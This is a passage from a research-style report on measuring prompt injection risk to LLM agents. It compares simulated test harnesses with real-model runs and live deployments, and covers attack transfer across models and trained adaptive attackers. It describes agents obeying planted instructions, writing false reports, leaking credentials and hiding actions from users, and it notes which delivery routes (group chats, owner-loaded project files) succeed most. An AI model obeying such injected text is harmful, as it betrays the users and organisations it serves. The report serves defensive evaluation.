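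| Effect of the warning (δ) | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.02 to 1.96 |

The code recovered the warning's effect almost exactly but underestimated the effect of attack strength by a third, with the true value barely inside the interval. Putting the estimates back into the simulation changed success rates for single attempts by two or three percentage points, so the errors made little practical difference.

This was a known-answer check, and it showed that the code works reasonably well on data that follow the formula. The result did not depend on how real models behave. A second fake model that broke the formula, for instance by obeying moderate attacks more than strong ones, as the first real model later did, would have shown whether the code detects when the curve doesn't fit.

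### The curve and the warning on a real model

The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to make a harmless tool call. They used six versions of the instruction, which they had ranked from weakest to strongest, and ran each version 24 times with the warning and 24 times without it.

| Attack level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
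|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, no warning | 4.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Obeyed, with warning | 0% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0% |

Under the formula, obedience has to rise with each level. In the real data, it rose to 50% at level 2 and then fell to 4.2%. With 24 trials, the true rate at level 2 could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, and a formal test rejected the formula's curve (p = 10⁻⁹).

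Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the levels are different kinds of attack and don't lie on a single scale of strength. A request attributed to the document's owner worked half the time, while a supposedly urgent system notice, which they had ranked higher, almost never did. No values of a and b would make the formula fit these results, because it can't produce a peak in the middle.

The warning had no detectable effect. The model obeyed in 20 of 144 trials without it and 18 of 144 with it. The estimated δ was 0.16, about a tenth of the assumed 1.5.

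At levels 4 and 5, only 58% and 50% of the model's outputs were tool calls of any kind, so the low figures there aren't evidence that it resisted the attacks. The other outputs contained no sign of a refusal, and the researchers didn't investigate why the model produced them.

### Full runs with two real models

The researchers then connected Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B to the full harness, with the same tasks, controls and scorer as in the simulation. They ran 156 attack trials on each model with each defence. The table compares the results with the simulation's figures for a single attack attempt. The simulated attacks were not identical to the real ones, so small differences between the columns mean little.

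| Defence | Simulated: attack succeeded | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: succeeded | 7B: proposed | 7B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning | 29% | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 16% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 53% | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Careless argument checks | 15% | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
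| Careful argument checks | 15% | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Strictest control | 4% | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Strictest control, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest control in place, the two models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, and the control let through 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks. Because the models proposed the action so often, these trials did test the control.

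With no defence, the simulated rate of 63% is close to the smaller model's 66% only by luck. The same model obeyed in only 14% of the calibration trials, and even the most effective attack there worked only half the time. A simulation tuned to those measurements would have given too low a rate for the full harness. Results for Qwen2.5-7B also vary between harnesses. Attacks on it succeeded in 86% of trials here, compared with an average of 25.8% in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, which used tasks from AgentDojo.

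### What carried over

The simulation predicted that a persistent attacker could still exploit one weakness under the strictest control. In one task, the agent has to write a report on pressure readings, and the planted text tells it to report false figures. The control allows the report because the task requires one. In the runs with real models, all the attacks that got past this control came from that task.

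The simulation correctly showed that the attack was possible, but real runs were needed to measure how often it would succeed against each model. With 12 attack trials per model on each task, the smaller model wrote the false report in 2 trials and the larger one in all 12.

The simulation also included a fully compromised model, which always obeys and tries every attack in the collection. It succeeded in 3 of the 13 tasks, though never with the most severe actions. Neither real model exceeded this limit. The real models faced a fixed set of attacks, which probably explains why those attacks succeeded in only one of the three tasks.

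The simulation also correctly predicted that the careless and careful versions of the control that checks arguments would perform about equally well unless the attacker varied how the arguments were written. Both real models gave nearly equal results for the two versions. The careful version is still much better. When the researchers passed 33 harmful variants directly to each control, the careless one would have allowed 18 and the careful one 6. A simulated attacker who kept varying the arguments succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the careless version and 31% against the careful one. Developers who tested only with real models and fixed attacks would have seen no reason to choose the careful version.

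These predictions succeeded because the controls and the scorer were the same code in both sets of runs. The agreement also follows partly from the test's design. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest control and the scorer use the same list of authorised actions, so if the list wrongly included a harmful action, the control would allow it and the scorer would not count it. The office assistant's developers would have the same problem if their email control and scorer both used a staff directory that contained the attacker's address.

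### What did not carry over

The predictions that failed were about how a model reacts to text. The curve was wrong for the only model on which the researchers tested it. The simulation assumed that the warning had a δ of 1.5. When we convert the results of the full runs to the formula's scale, δ was roughly 1.6 on the larger model but only 0.1 on the smaller one. For the warning with spotlighting, the assumed δ was 2.3, and the results were roughly 2.1 on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one. Someone who had run only the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, might have concluded that the simulation was well calibrated.

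The simulation was also inaccurate for runs without an attack. The simulated agent completed every task with no defence and 98% behind the strictest control. The real 1.5B model completed 50% with no defence and 71% behind the control. In 40% of its undefended runs, it took an unauthorised action even though there was no attack, and the control improved its results by blocking such actions. The simulated model never made this kind of mistake, so the simulation could only show the control slightly reducing task completion. Qwen2.5-7B, which made no such mistakes either, completed 99% of tasks both with and without the control.

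The simulated and real results differed most for the detector. In the simulation, spotlighting and the detector failed in 99.8% of campaigns of ten attempts and 100% of campaigns of up to 25. The researchers didn't run such campaigns with real models. Instead, they used each task's success rate in the single-attempt runs to calculate how often at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed, which gave 38% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one.

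The smaller model's figure is lower than one might expect because the successes were concentrated in a few tasks, and repeating an attack doesn't help on a task where it never works. The attack that did best against the detector succeeded in 21% of single attempts. If it had that chance on every task, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 90% of the time.

The 0% for the larger model is less certain than its reported interval of 0% to 0% suggests. The interval comes from resampling the runs, and resampling runs that all failed can only produce more failures. The 156 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2% per attempt. At 2%, a campaign of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 18% of the time.

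These figures also don't refute the assumption that a detector weakens as an attacker adapts to it, because they were calculated with the same chance of success on every attempt. When the researchers reran the simulation with the obedience rates from the calibration and a detector that always caught 60% of attacks, 86.5% of ten-attempt campaigns succeeded. Removing the assumed decay therefore closed only a small part of the gap between 99.8% and 38%. Much of the rest probably arose because the detector was better than assumed against these attacks and because success was uneven across tasks. How well the detector would work against an attacker who studied it remains unknown.

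The researchers could have taken a warning from a second simulation, which they had built separately. Its results agreed with the first simulation's for the external controls, but persistent attacks on spotlighting, with or without the detector, succeeded in only about 22% to 45% of cases instead of 100%. This difference showed that the detector result depended on how the researchers had modelled persistence. The agreement on external controls was weak evidence because the two simulations shared many assumptions.

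The results better supported the weaker claim that repeated attempts get past a warning. By the same calculation, ten attempts would get past it in 91% of campaigns against the smaller model and 85% against the larger one.

### How far the study can be trusted

Two of the researchers separately labelled 200 attack trials by hand, without seeing the automatic scorer's verdicts, and agreed with them on at least 96% of each sample. The scorer recognised a false report only if it contained an exact phrase, so it may have missed false reports worded differently. In 13% of the smaller model's attack trials, the run ended with output that nobody could interpret, so the researchers treat that model's attack success rates as minimums.

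The calibration is harder to check because the researchers didn't keep its raw log. They had to reconstruct the counts from printed percentages, and nobody can reanalyse the original responses. They did keep the logs of the full runs.

Both real models are small and come from the same family, so the results provide little evidence about the much more capable models that companies use in 2026. The real runs also used static attacks, so they didn't test the simulation's predictions about attackers who adapt.

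Human approval appeared only in the simulation. The simulated reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests at first and became less reliable as requests accumulated. With this reviewer and no external control, a compromised model always got a severe action approved eventually. Denying every request after the first in a trial cut that rate to 17.3%. Placing the reviewer behind the strictest control, to check actions taken after the agent had read untrusted material, reduced the average remaining harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Like other fixed rules, the cap on requests is sound because it limits how many chances the attacker gets. The percentages depend on a formula for human attention that nobody has compared with real reviewers, and the researchers' formula for a model's attention failed its first comparison with real models.

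### A simulation based on published results

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) makes a similar comparison. The model under study helps security staff read logs, and attackers can plant text in those logs by sending traffic to a company's servers. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst with obedience rates taken from earlier research on prompt injection. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini across 48 combinations of four attack types, four defences and three tasks.

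The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.22 when the task was to classify log entries, 0.42 for summarising them and 0.47 for recommending a response. The simulation's average errors were 30, 27 and 22 percentage points. Guessing that no attack would ever succeed would have given smaller average errors on all three tasks, at about 13, 26 and 13 points.

The simulation was most wrong about plain commands to disregard earlier instructions. It predicted that these would succeed in 92% of classification trials with no defence, but the real success rate was 0%. Such commands had worked well in the older studies, and Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have since trained models to resist them. For one attack on summaries, which imitated the structure of the log, the simulation predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%, but it underestimated how well this attack would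 work against defences.

Aljumaily and colleagues mostly assumed their values, while Pandey and Bhujang took theirs from published measurements. Both sets of values were badly wrong for some attacks. In each comparison, the simulated and real results also matched closely in one condition, which would have misled the researchers if they had checked only that condition.

### How software testing handled a similar question

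Software engineers have long had a similar problem in measuring how many real faults a set of tests would detect, because nobody knows all the faults in a program. They therefore make many small changes to the code, such as swapping one operator for another, and count how many of these artificial faults the tests catch. They call the altered programs "mutants" and the share that the tests catch the "mutation score".

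Researchers disputed for years whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults. Andrews (2005) found that generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. But the real faults came from a single program of about 6,000 lines, and another team, using the same program, later found only a weak relationship.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) provides far better evidence. The researchers isolated 357 faults that developers had fixed in five large Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the set that includes the exposing test should also catch more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults.

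They then examined the other 27% by hand. Matching some of these faults would require better ways of generating mutants. But 17% of all the faults had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which a small change to correct code can't imitate. From this examination, Just and colleagues could say which kinds of fault their conclusion didn't cover.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) later qualified this result in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*. They pointed out that a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it is larger. Among sets of equal size, mutation scores correlated weakly with real fault detection, although the sets with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones.

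Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. This time, the size of a test set mattered little. Models whose tests caught more mutants also tended to write tests that caught more real faults, with a correlation of 0.86, but the relationship was weak among test sets from the same model. The method doesn't apply when the code given to the model already contains the fault, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, which excludes any test that exposes the fault.

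The realism of artificial faults also depends on how they are made. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two methods. Faults introduced into the data or training code before training resembled real faults more closely than changes made to a finished model. They also took much more computation to produce, because each one required retraining the model.

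Research on mutation testing gives some support to planting defects in a harness, as Chen did with scorers, because a planted defect is an artificial fault in ordinary code. It gives much less support to using simulated models, because mutation testing evaluates real tests and only the fault is artificial.

The method is still worth copying. Prompt injection researchers could collect results from many real models on the same attacks, compare them with a simulation's predictions, and classify the failures by cause. The two comparisons in this section cover only three models in total. The work of Zhao and colleagues also suggests checking separately whether a simulation can rank models, attacks and defences, since it may rank one of these correctly and another incorrectly. The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues ranked the nine defences in nearly the same order as the runs with Qwen2.5-7B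 did, and the only clear reversal was between the detector and the strictest control. This is a modest success, because many of the defences add to a weaker one, which made most of the order easy to guess. The assumed ranking of the six attacks, which was harder to guess, was wrong.

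## Real models: how far results carry to other models and stronger attackers

Aljumaily and colleagues ran two real models from the same family in their full harness, and a warning in the prompt helped one but did almost nothing for the other. Current models from different developers differ far more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica reported that attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

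No single stub can represent that range. One that always obeys would have a rate close to Nemotron's but more than 40 times Gemini's, and a simulated model tuned to match Gemini would greatly underestimate Nemotron's rate. Results from one real model can't represent the others either.

The ranking of models can also depend on the test, even among models from one developer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in a Gray Swan test, at 2.0% after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's browser tests, however, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Those figures are for the models alone. With the protective software that Anthropic includes in some products, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios, but a company that connects the model to its own software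 can't rely on that result.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers use a transfer matrix to show how often attacks carry from one model to another. Each row is a source model and each column is a target model. Each cell gives the share of the attacks that worked on the source that also work on the target.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models as agents that browse copies of popular websites. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted messages, which made 630 cases, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. All six models date from 2025, so the rates are history, but the matrix is a good one to learn from. This is part of it:

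| Attacks that worked on | Also worked on GPT-5 | Also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Also worked on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80 attacks) | – | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128 attacks) | 56.2% | – | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273 attacks) | 26.0% | 39.2% | – |

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones, so an attacker can develop attacks on the strongest model and expect them to work on the others.

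The contrast between 82.5% and 39.1% is less informative than it looks. Every model faced the same 630 attacks, and 71 of them worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 are 88.8% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 but 26.0% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the second percentage would have been only 29%. In a comparison like this, a model that few attacks work on will tend to have a high transfer rate, whatever the reason. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate of 17% may reflect a lack of skill more than resistance. The attacks that worked on it still transferred to other models 70% of the time on average, the second-highest rate of the six.

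The overlap is larger than chance would produce. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 35 attacks would have worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, half the actual number.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the contest that NIST described. Participants attacked one model at a time, trying to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

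This asymmetry is not a mathematical necessity, because each row contains different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to break a well-trained model, and that other models share this weakness. That is plausible, but the Opus row includes only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model for use on others, which the researchers say may have inflated the transfer rates. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan contest worked on other models.

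An attack may also fail when repeated on the model it came from. In the rerun, at least half of the attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, but not all did. If an attack works only half the time on its source model, a 50% transfer rate may therefore mean that it works just as well on the other model.

### Why a success rate doesn't follow the attack

Suppose the company learns that 89% of the attacks that work on its current model also work on a model it is considering. It might want to calculate the new model's attack success rate from this. Let p₁ be the rate on the current model, t the share of its successful attacks that carry over, and r the share of its failed attacks that work on the new model. The new model's rate is

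p₂ = t·p₁ + r·(1 − p₁)

With GPT-5 as the current model and DeepSeek-R1 as the new one, p₁ is 12.7% and t is 88.8%. Those two numbers only narrow p₂ to between 11% and 99%, so calculating it also requires r. Of the 550 attacks that failed on GPT-5, 202 worked on DeepSeek-R1, so r is 36.7% and p₂ is 43.3%. A developer who had kept only the attacks that worked on GPT-5 could not have calculated r or p₂, and would have measured a success rate of 88.8% on DeepSeek-R1, about twice the rate on the full set.

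The rerun by Dziemian and colleagues shows how much a collection of successful attacks can distort a comparison between models. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. In the rerun, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the most vulnerable.

The tests of each model also included the attacks that had already succeeded against it, as did the tests of the trial model in *AutoRedClaw*. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them probably came from the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it.

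The same bias affects comparisons between versions. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added after the contest, had a rate of 16% in the rerun, which Dziemian and colleagues call a substantial improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the collection included attacks selected for breaking the older model and none selected for breaking the newer one, so the true improvement may be smaller. The other added model, Kimi K2 with its "thinking" mode off, answered without first reasoning at length. Its rate was 35%, compared with 30% with thinking on. The added version did worse even though the collection was biased in its favour, which makes it more believable that thinking helped.

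### An attacker trained on one model and tried on six others

The attacks so far have been fixed texts. An attacker who can write new text for each case is a more serious test of transfer. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (September 2026) trained a small language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeded. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, every attempt failed, so it got no reward and learned nothing. They therefore started with less resistant target models and moved to more resistant ones in stages.

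The researchers tested the trained attacker on AgentDyn, which has 560 injection cases involving shopping, software projects and daily life. The attacker succeeded against Terra in 18.3% of single attempts. When it could write ten injections for each case, at least one worked in 45.0% of cases. The researchers then used the same attacker, without further training, on six models it had not been trained against. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDyn's standard one.

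| Target model | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The attacks also worked on the other six models, but success rates varied. Terra's 45.0% was close to the rate for GPT-6-Luna but differed by more than 20 percentage points from the rates for four of the remaining five. The fixed attack was even less useful as a guide because its success rate was 0% on both Gemini-3.6-flash and DeepSeek-v4-flash, so it did not distinguish between them.

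These rates are best read as minimums. When the researchers trained the attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same training also raised its success rate against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%. It is still uncertain whether GPT-6-Luna is more vulnerable than Muse-Spark-1.2, as the table suggests. The original attacker had trained only on OpenAI models, which may have made it better at attacking GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, and nobody has published its results after the same extra training on GPT-6-Luna.

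The tasks mattered about as much as the model. The attacker, which had trained only on AgentDyn's software tasks, succeeded against GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts in 80.0% of those cases and 15.0% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, where it had not trained, its success rate against Terra was 17.7% on the office tasks and 91.4% on the Slack tasks. If the company's assistant began answering Slack messages as well as reading files, a result from the office tasks could badly understate the risk.

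Smaller details can also have large effects. For two of their tasks, Korgul and colleagues slightly reworded the planted messages to mention what the user had asked for. The messages' average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery task. The effect varied by model. On the delivery task, the rate rose from 0% to 31.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 22.9% to 20.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

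### When a low rate is due to a weak attacker

The zeros in the fixed-attack column repeat an older pattern in research on defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue that the original tests were flawed because they used either a fixed list of attacks or weak automated methods not designed with the defence in mind.

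Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD is a more recent example. Its developers trained it specifically to resist adaptive attacks. The fixed attack succeeded against it in 3.6% of cases, but the trained attacker, which had never trained on this model, succeeded in 87.1% within ten attempts. NIST has warned since January 2025 that tests of agent hijacking have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to particular targets.

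An adaptive attack may still be too weak. Before training their attacker in stages, Yin and colleagues tried two existing methods that also learn from the target's responses. Both scored 0% against Terra, even with ten attempts per case. A developer who stopped there could have truthfully reported that the model withstood two state-of-the-art adaptive attacks.

A check on an easier target would not have exposed the weakness. One of the two methods, PISmith, had succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent. An attack may therefore work very well on one model and be useless against another. The only convincing proof that an attack is strong enough for a given model is that it sometimes succeeds against that model. By Kaur's reasoning, an attack that never succeeds provides no evidence that the model is safe.

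High success rates also require careful interpretation. Dziemian and colleagues describe their contest figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, since participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the figures are averages over everyone who entered, including people with little experience. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone that skilled might well exceed the average, so the average isn't an upper bound on what the best attackers could do with the same information.

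### Several attempts at the same target

As NIST's early experiments showed, an attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. To predict the increase, people often assume that every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, in which case at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Terra, p was 18.3%, so at least one of ten attempts should have succeeded in 87% of cases, but the actual figure was 45.0%. For GPT-6-Luna, the formula gives 91% and the actual figure was 47.3%.

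The formula fails because some cases are much easier to attack than others, as in the runs by Aljumaily and colleagues. All of the attacker's successes against Terra came from 45.0% of the cases, and about 41% of the attempts on those cases succeeded. When the chance of success varies between cases, the formula always overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed, even if the attempts on each case are independent.

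A developer therefore can't work out a single-attempt rate from a rate for repeated attempts, or the other way round. For example, Gray Swan measured a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the average single-attempt rate could be as low as 0.13%, if every scenario was equally hard, or as high as 2.0%, if the attack always worked in one scenario out of 50 and never in the others.

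After 500 attempts, an attacker's success rate would be 49% under the first possibility and still 2.0% under the second. Under the second, the company could also fix the problem by finding the few weak scenarios. To tell the two possibilities apart, the company would need results for each scenario at several numbers of attempts.

The same reasoning applies to the tracker's highest score, Nemotron's 94.3% within 15 attacks, which is consistent with a single-attempt rate as low as 17%. A simulated model that follows injected instructions in 94.3% of single attempts could therefore do so more than five times as often as Nemotron.

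The contest provides some evidence that persistent attackers can succeed even against resistant models. Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. But participants changed their attacks as they went, so this growth reflects learning as well as repetition.

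Few developers publish the data needed for these comparisons. VentureBeat surveyed safety documents from four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection tests.

### Single prompts and conversations

An attacker who receives replies can adapt the attack after each one. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares such conversations with single prompts. Cisco's researchers tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 attacks in conversations. They sent the attacks directly to the models instead of planting them in documents, and the models had no surrounding software. The rates therefore don't apply to an agent like the office assistant, but the comparison between single prompts and conversations is still useful.

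| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning have almost the same rate on single prompts, but in conversations Nova had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A company choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would pick a different model depending on whether it used the single-prompt or the conversation results.

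Conley and Chang conclude that a model's performance on single prompts doesn't reliably predict its performance in conversations. They don't claim to know why. The length of the exchange may not be the only reason, because they drew the prompts and the conversations from separate sets of attacks, so the requests may have differed in subject as well as form. That could help explain why all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations, even though one would expect a persistent attacker to have the advantage there.

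The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate in conversations, a larger difference than that between many pairs of models. Kimi K2's rate was also lower with reasoning on, but the difference was much smaller. A published rate could therefore be wrong for a developer who uses the same model with a different reasoning setting.

Some attackers can learn from replies without holding a conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which the attacking model receives the target's responses from earlier rounds and revises its approach, while the target starts afresh each round. First-round success rates were 0% to 1%, so a harness that stopped after one round could not have distinguished between the targets.

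Which of these tests resembles an attack on the office assistant depends on what the attacker gets back. Someone who plants a passage in a supplier's document and gets no response can make only a fixed attack, however often the assistant opens the file. If the assistant emails the supplier a list of missing forms, the attacker can tell from that email whether the passage had any effect and send a revised document the next day, which the assistant may process with no memory of the first.

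## Simulated tools and users compared with real deployments

Most prompt injection tests that use a real model still simulate the tools, outside services and user. For example, an office assistant might run on the model a company plans to use, but read an invented inbox and send email through a function that always returns "sent". Such a test can measure how often the model follows planted instructions, but the simulated parts may change what the model reads, what it can access and whether it treats the situation as real.

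### What a simulated tool leaves out

A simulated tool usually works on the first call, returns clean results, doesn't check who is calling it and keeps no data after the trial ends. Each of these differences from a real tool can raise or lower the attack success rate.

| Left out | Why the measured rate could be too high | Why the measured rate could be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A real mail server might reject the message | An error message might give the attacker an excuse for another request |
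| Clutter | In a full inbox, the assistant might never open the planted email | Among many genuine instructions, the planted one would stand out less |
| Permissions | The real account might have no access to the bank details | The real account might have access to much more |
| Side effects | A colleague might notice the change and undo it | A change saved today might cause harm in a later session |

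Clutter also affects how useful a defence looks. *AgentDyn* (2026) lists the absence of helpful instructions as a drawback of AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. In a real office, a supplier's email may contain a legitimate instruction about which form to use. The instruction filter that stopped every attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo might delete that instruction too, but a benchmark without helpful instructions can't detect this problem.

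Some testers use a language model to simulate tools, as in *ToolEmu*, a system from 2023. The model writes each tool response during the test. This lets testers cover many tools without programming them, but each response is only a guess at what the real tool would return.

### The same attacks in simulators and on GitHub

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks in simulators and on a live service. They studied agents that automatically review code submitted by outsiders on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Their software creates a temporary project, submits the attack, lets GitHub run the agent and inspects the project. They also built the attacks into three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They could compare 69 combinations of attack, user task and model across GitHub and all three simulators, and the attack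 succeeded on GitHub in 14 of them.

| Simulator | Successes on GitHub that it predicted (of 14) | Failures on GitHub that it counted as successes (of 55) | Verdicts that matched GitHub's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks even when the model obeyed the injected instructions. For example, GitHub's setup step saves a credential on the machine where the agent runs. In the simulators, an agent that followed the instruction to look for this credential found nothing, so the attack counted as a failure. AgentDojo also allowed attacks that GitHub's setup would have stopped by hiding some credentials from the agent and blocking connections to outside servers.

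The last column is a poor guide to quality. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched GitHub more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed. The overall attack success rates would also have been misleading. They were close, at 17% (12 of 69) in AgentDojo and 20% (14 of 69) on GitHub, but only four of the 12 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo also succeeded on GitHub.

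These figures don't show how often simulators miss attacks in general. Isbarov and colleagues designed six of their ten attacks to depend on details of a live machine, and none of the three simulators was meant to reproduce GitHub. The researchers say that adding those details to a simulator would narrow the gap.

A simulator that omits a detail can also hide the value of a defence. On GitHub, a one-line setting that stops the setup step from saving the credential reduced successful attacks from nine of nine to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary tasks. In a simulator that never contained the credential, the same setting would appear to have no effect.

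Whether an attack works can also depend on how the text reaches the model. The agents' software loads certain project files as instructions from the project's owner, even when an outsider has just submitted them. In 10 of 14 comparisons, an attack worked from such a file but failed when the researchers put the same text in the description of the submission. A simulator that delivers all planted text as an ordinary tool result would miss this difference.

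Results also differ between real platforms. One attack, placed in the description and meant to steal a credential, failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, a similar service, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These rates are rough, since five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

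Even a live test can mislead if the tester has permissions that the expected attacker would lack. The researchers tried an attack that planted text in the error logs of a project's automatic tests. It succeeded in all five runs from the project owner's account. When they tried it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the agent, so the outsiders they were worried about could not use the attack.

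### Tests in working applications

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, gave the personal agent OpenClaw its own server, test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Every attack sent through a group chat worked on every model.

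The 15 group-chat attacks account for most of the successes behind the lowest score, 10.7%. That rate is 18 successes, so only three of the other 154 attacks, or about 2%, worked against that model. If half of the suite had used group chats, the model's rate would have been about 51%. The company would therefore need to know how much of its assistant's outside text arrives by each route before using the overall figure. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same attacks with simulated services, so their results don't show how much the live accounts mattered.

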